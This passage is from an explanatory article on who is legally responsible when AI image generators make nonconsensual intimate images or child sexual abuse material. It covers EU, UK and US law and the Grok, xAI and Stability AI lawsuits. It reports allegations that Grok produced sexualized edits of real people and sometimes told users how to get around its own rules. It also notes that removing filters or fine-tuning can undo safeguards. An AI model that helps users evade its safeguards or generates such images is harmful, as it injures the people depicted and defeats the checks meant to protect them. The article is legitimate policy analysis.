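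Cloudflare's *Partnering with Black Forest Labs to bring FLUX.2 [dev] to Workers AI* (2025) announces Cloudflare's hosted version of the model, which it calls "the licensed version". The post covers picture quality, product photography and sample code, including a request that combines two uploaded pictures, one of them named "me.png". It doesn't mention filters or who has to provide them. Cloudflare's terms of service may well assign that duty, but an app company that learned about the model from this post could reasonably assume that Cloudflare or Black Forest Labs had taken care of safety.

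These documents also do little for the woman in the photo. A license is an agreement between the developer and whoever accepts it, so normally only Black Forest Labs can enforce the filter condition. If the company doesn't find out that an app has dropped its filters, or decides not to act, she can't enforce the license herself and has to rely on the law.

### Who is a provider, and who is a deployer?

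The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, divides duties mostly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. People who use a system privately are not deployers.

Black Forest Labs would call the app company a deployer, but if that company sells the app under its own name, EU law probably treats it as a provider. A design studio that edits clients' photos with the app would be a deployer. The user with the colleague's photo would be neither if he acted privately.

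The law is less clear about developers that only publish weights. EU law distinguishes an AI system from the model inside it, and its new ban on intimate imagery covers systems. Weights alone look like a model, but Black Forest Labs also supplies code and filters, which makes its download look more like a system. Giving the download away doesn't exempt the company, because under the AI Act, supplying a system in the course of a commercial activity counts as making it available "whether in return for payment or free of charge" (quoted in *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur).

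### The ban that applies from 2 December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds two prohibited practices to the AI Act. One concerns systems that produce realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions start on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* and the law firm Abreu Advogados.

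The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026. EDRi, an association of digital-rights groups, calls the result rushed in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) and argues that legislators should have used the AI Act's regular review of its prohibitions. It also objects that European companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home.

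The ban works differently for providers and deployers. Here is how it would probably apply to some simple cases involving adults:

| Case | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photos and doesn't ask for their consent | Yes, to the company, because this is the app's purpose |
| A company sells a general photo editor that readily undresses people and has no effective safeguards | Yes, to the company |
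| A company sells the same editor with up-to-date, tested safeguards and fixes the gaps that people report | Probably not |
| An advertising agency uses the editor without safeguards, but only for ordinary advertisements | Not to the agency, though it does to the editor's provider |
| A film studio gets around good safeguards to make a nude picture of an actress without her consent | Yes, to the studio |
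| Someone does the same at home for private reasons | No, but criminal law may apply |

A general-purpose generator with reasonable and adequate safeguards falls outside the ban. The ban covers such a system only if the forbidden pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without "significant technical modification", and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse.

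Safeguards of this kind are no defense for a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden material. An app for making nude pictures of consenting adults remains legal, but its provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the pictured person's consent. Consent is irrelevant for child sexual abuse material, where the exception is for work that national law permits, such as police investigations or testing whether a generator complies with the ban.

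The European Union lists trained-in safeguards for providers, such as cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse, and external ones, such as prompt filters, output controls, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the forbidden images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways. No particular safeguard is compulsory, so a hosted service could in principle rely on filters alone.

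The word "demonstrably" could change what developers publish. Black Forest Labs has published only relative figures for its models, but a regulator would need to know how often they fail. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a "reproducible" result, since the regulation gives no figure. Getting a harmful image on 2% of attempts could easily count as reproducible for a patient user on his own computer, but hardly on a service that closes his account after ten blocked requests.

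Providers also have to correct misuse after release. A hosted service can tighten a filter the same day and, under the regulation's guidance, may also be expected to track and report misuse. Open-weight developers can't change downloaded copies, so legislators required only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and the text names open-source releases as an example. This is fair in one sense, but it gives developers of open models a lighter duty after release, so the safeguards they build in beforehand matter more.

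The new EU ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts, such as genitals or exposed breasts and buttocks, or of sexual activity. It doesn't cover the medical publisher's anatomical torso or the painted Venus, provided that neither realistically shows an identifiable person. It also doesn't cover most pictures of real adults in bikinis, which made up much of what Grok produced in January. A company could comply with the ban and still let users make such pictures, unless another law prohibited it.

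### What changes when someone modifies the generator

How much responsibility an open-weight developer keeps depends on the phrase "without requiring significant technical modification". Neither the article nor its explanatory text defines "significant".

Leaving out the filters that come with FLUX.2 dev almost certainly does not meet that threshold, because the generator stays the same. A developer who relied only on such filters would therefore have a weak case that its safeguards were adequate, whatever the license requires. Black Forest Labs is in a better position because it also built safeguards into the weights.

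Training the generator on explicit pictures looks more like a significant modification. Whoever does that and offers the result to others would be the provider of a new system, and the ban would apply to them directly. But many cases fall in between. One person can train an adapter that thousands of others then add to their own copies in minutes. The person who trained it made a significant modification, but the others only downloaded it. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless pictures can also bring back an erased concept, so a provider might become responsible for an ability it never meant to restore.

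The AI Act has a more detailed rule on modification, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in certain products or in sensitive decisions about people. Ordinary image generators are usually not high-risk. Someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over as its provider. Under the amended text, the original provider must still help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

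The app company that builds on FLUX.2 dev has no equivalent. It would benefit from the same information, especially a list of the kinds of requests that still succeed, because it could aim its filters at them. Publishing the list would also help people who want to misuse the model, so the developer would have to share it privately with companies it knows.

Who enforces the rules also depends on which companies are involved. The European Commission does so if the same corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. National authorities handle most other cases. The Commission would therefore oversee Grok on X, while a national regulator would oversee the small company's photo app.

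### Whom British and American rules bind

In the UK, the user can be criminally responsible. According to the communications regulator Ofcom (2026), sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already an offense, and creating or requesting one has also been illegal since 6 February 2026. The new law covers the co-worker in the example even if he never showed the picture to anyone.

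The UK's Online Safety Act, by contrast, mainly binds services where users share content with each other. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. The Act doesn't cover a generator that only answers one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography. Ofcom could therefore act against the photo app if it let users share pictures with each other, but for a private edit it would have little power beyond requiring age checks for pornography. Data protection law fills some of this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, is investigating how Grok was developed and deployed, including whether the companies had safeguards against harmful edits of people's photos.

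The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It places duties on the person who publishes an image and the site that displays it, but not on a developer merely for making the generator. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Senate has also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue over such images in federal court.

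California Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded that xAI stop creating such pictures and stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation, according to his office's January 2026 press release, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. If his reading of the state's laws holds, a company can be liable for pictures that its users request.

### Grok: one owner for the model, the chatbot and the platform

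xAI can't easily shift responsibility for Grok's images to an independent host or app company. It made the generator and the chatbot, and X displayed the pictures. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. Several regulators and groups of plaintiffs have taken action, but none of the cases below has produced a ruling on who is liable.

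| Proceeding | Against | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom investigation, UK | X | Protecting UK users from illegal content | Narrowed in October, no provisional decision |
| California attorney general | xAI | Creating and facilitating the images | Cease-and-desist letter in January |
| Class action by women, federal court in California | xAI | Defective product, negligence, privacy and other claims | Judge refused in September to pause or move the case |
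| Class action over pictures of minors, same court | xAI and Stability AI | Trafficking and child-exploitation claims | Plaintiffs added Stability AI |
| Virginia and Oregon, state courts | SpaceX, X, SpaceX Super Intelligence | Consumer protection | Filed on 23 November |

Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) page, last updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator has dropped, for now, the part about protecting children from pornography. It had found that some age-restricted material remained visible to unverified accounts, and X fixed this. The case now concerns illegal content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to cut off payments or block the site.

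Although the same company owns X and Grok, Ofcom could investigate how the pictures spread on X but not how the separate Grok app made them, because its powers depend on the type of service. The company nevertheless agreed to changes after talks with the regulator. Ofcom says the company restricted the standalone app from generating pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and later blocked pornographic pictures for people with UK internet addresses. Those restrictions don't have the force of a ruling, and Ofcom says it will monitor them.

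In *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok*, the California Attorney General criticized the "spicy mode" that xAI offered for explicit content and used in its marketing. A letter two days later gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing.

The first class action began after a woman in South Carolina posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a bikini. According to Hendrix, the picture stayed up for three days and X refused to remove it. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which her lawyers filed on 23 January, alleges that xAI abandoned industry-standard safeguards. It cites Grok's published instructions, which said there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless a policy specified otherwise. If a court accepts that those instructions governed image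 requests, the plaintiffs won't have to show that a safeguard failed, because xAI had chosen not to have one.

So far the judge has decided only preliminary questions. The women may keep their names secret (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*), and the case stays in California (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

xAI has used its terms of service to challenge where someone who says she is a victim can sue. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York over explicit pictures that she says Grok made of her. xAI then sued her in Texas, alleging that her choice of court breached its terms. On 20 October, a Texas judge refused to dismiss the company's suit (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). Such terms normally bind only people who have accepted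 them, so someone who has never had an account is in a better position to choose her court than someone who uses the service.

The newest cases come from Virginia and Oregon. Virginia claims in its complaint that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). It also alleges that the companies misled consumers about the January restrictions, because the standalone app and website could still make the pictures. The state's investigators found that Grok sometimes gave users instructions for getting around its own rules. Virginia wants the companies to give up their gains and pay a penalty for each wilful violation.

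SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool, that it had acted promptly, and that people who try to make such material should face prosecution. The company has no outside deployer to blame and has placed the responsibility on users. Many of those users did break the law, but that doesn't answer the states' claim about what the companies chose to build and what they told customers. A British member of parliament, Jess Asato, has also sued, alleging that Grok users made sexualized pictures of her. In that case the company argues that obviously fictitious AI-made material can't breach anyone's privacy. If a court accepted that defense, it would help every party in the chain, including the user.

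### The case that brings the split back

The second class action does involve separate companies. According to SFist's *Teens Sue xAI, Allege Grok Was Used to Create Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026), three Tennessee teenagers allege that someone turned their yearbook and social media photos into sexual pictures and videos. He allegedly used another company's app that ran on xAI's technology, not Grok itself. The plaintiffs claim that xAI licensed its technology to outside developers, some of them overseas, in a way that let it distance itself from liability. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) say that xAI profited from this licensing while refusing to adopt standard protections against child sexual abuse material.

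If the app sent its requests to xAI's servers, as apps built on hosted models usually do, xAI could have checked every request and every picture. The license would then have added another party without reducing xAI's control, whereas a developer that releases a model's weights loses that control.

The plaintiffs later amended the complaint to cover open-weight models as well. According to Lieff Cabraser, it now names Stability AI, whose open models allegedly became the basis for other companies' "nudify" apps. The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI trained early versions on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse material. They also allege that when a later version with stronger restrictions proved less popular, the company removed those restrictions from the next one to drive growth. This seems to describe the change from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 2.1. Stability AI said at the time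 that the strict filter had removed too many ordinary pictures of people. Both accounts could be true, so the court may have to decide whether the looser filter made child sexual abuse material easier to produce, and whether the company should have expected it.

Two new plaintiffs in the amended complaint allege harm from the Grok app itself, and their claims also concern what happened afterwards. One says her stepfather made about 7,000 sexual pictures of her from a childhood photo. According to the complaint, xAI's report to the US clearinghouse for such cases contained only the original innocent photo, without the generated pictures or the internet address investigators needed. These are allegations, but they point to a duty that only the operator of a service can fulfill, because the developer of a downloaded generator has no logs to hand over.

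### Does the deployer's knowledge excuse the developer?

Developers who pass duties on to deployers argue that only the deployer knows the context, and for many pictures they are right. Black Forest Labs can't tell whether a nude torso is for an anatomy textbook or whether the woman in a photo agreed to the edit, but the app company can at least ask. EU law reflects this by requiring the provider of an app for intimate pictures to collect consent and by making deployers responsible for the purpose for which they use a generator.

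But child sexual abuse material is unacceptable in every context, apart from a few lawful uses by police and testers. A developer doesn't need to know anything about its customers to remove such material from the training data and train the generator not to draw it. The teenagers' lawyers also argue that a generator able to make sexual pictures of adults can't reliably avoid making them of children. Stability AI's then chief executive made a similar point in 2022, and the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues support it. If the lawyers are right, a developer's decision to allow adult nudity also affects how much of the safety work it can leave to others.

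The small company in the example knows its users, but it may lack the testers and the expertise in adversarial prompts to act on that knowledge, whereas Black Forest Labs could hire an outside firm to test its models. A license that requires a filter, without information on what the filter has to catch, assigns the task to the less prepared party.

Critics reply that a developer who relies on a removable filter shifts the duty to prevent harmful images to someone who may ignore it. They are clearly right about people who want forbidden images, since a license condition has little force against a hobbyist the developer can't find.

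The criticism is weaker when the deployer is a business, because the duty passes to a company that can be held to it. An app company has a name, a bank account and usually an app store listing, and from December it also risks breaching the EU ban itself. Requiring developers to put every safeguard in the weights wouldn't create a permanent barrier either, because further training can undo much of that protection. Critics can reasonably ask that removing a safeguard take considerable skill and money, and the EU's wording about significant modification would reward roughly that.

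Grok shows that keeping control with the developer, as the critics prefer, doesn't ensure that safeguards are used. xAI kept control and could have filtered every request from the start, yet millions of the harmful images appeared. Developer control does make it possible to hold one company to account, as regulators and state attorneys general are now trying to do.

The woman in the photo still has to find someone who can compensate her. The co-worker may have committed a crime but have no money, and the app company may be tiny or based abroad. Black Forest Labs may have done far more than its rivals to prevent such edits, and she would have to show that this wasn't enough. The claim against Stability AI could lead an American court to decide whether someone in her position can hold the developer of an open model liable at all.
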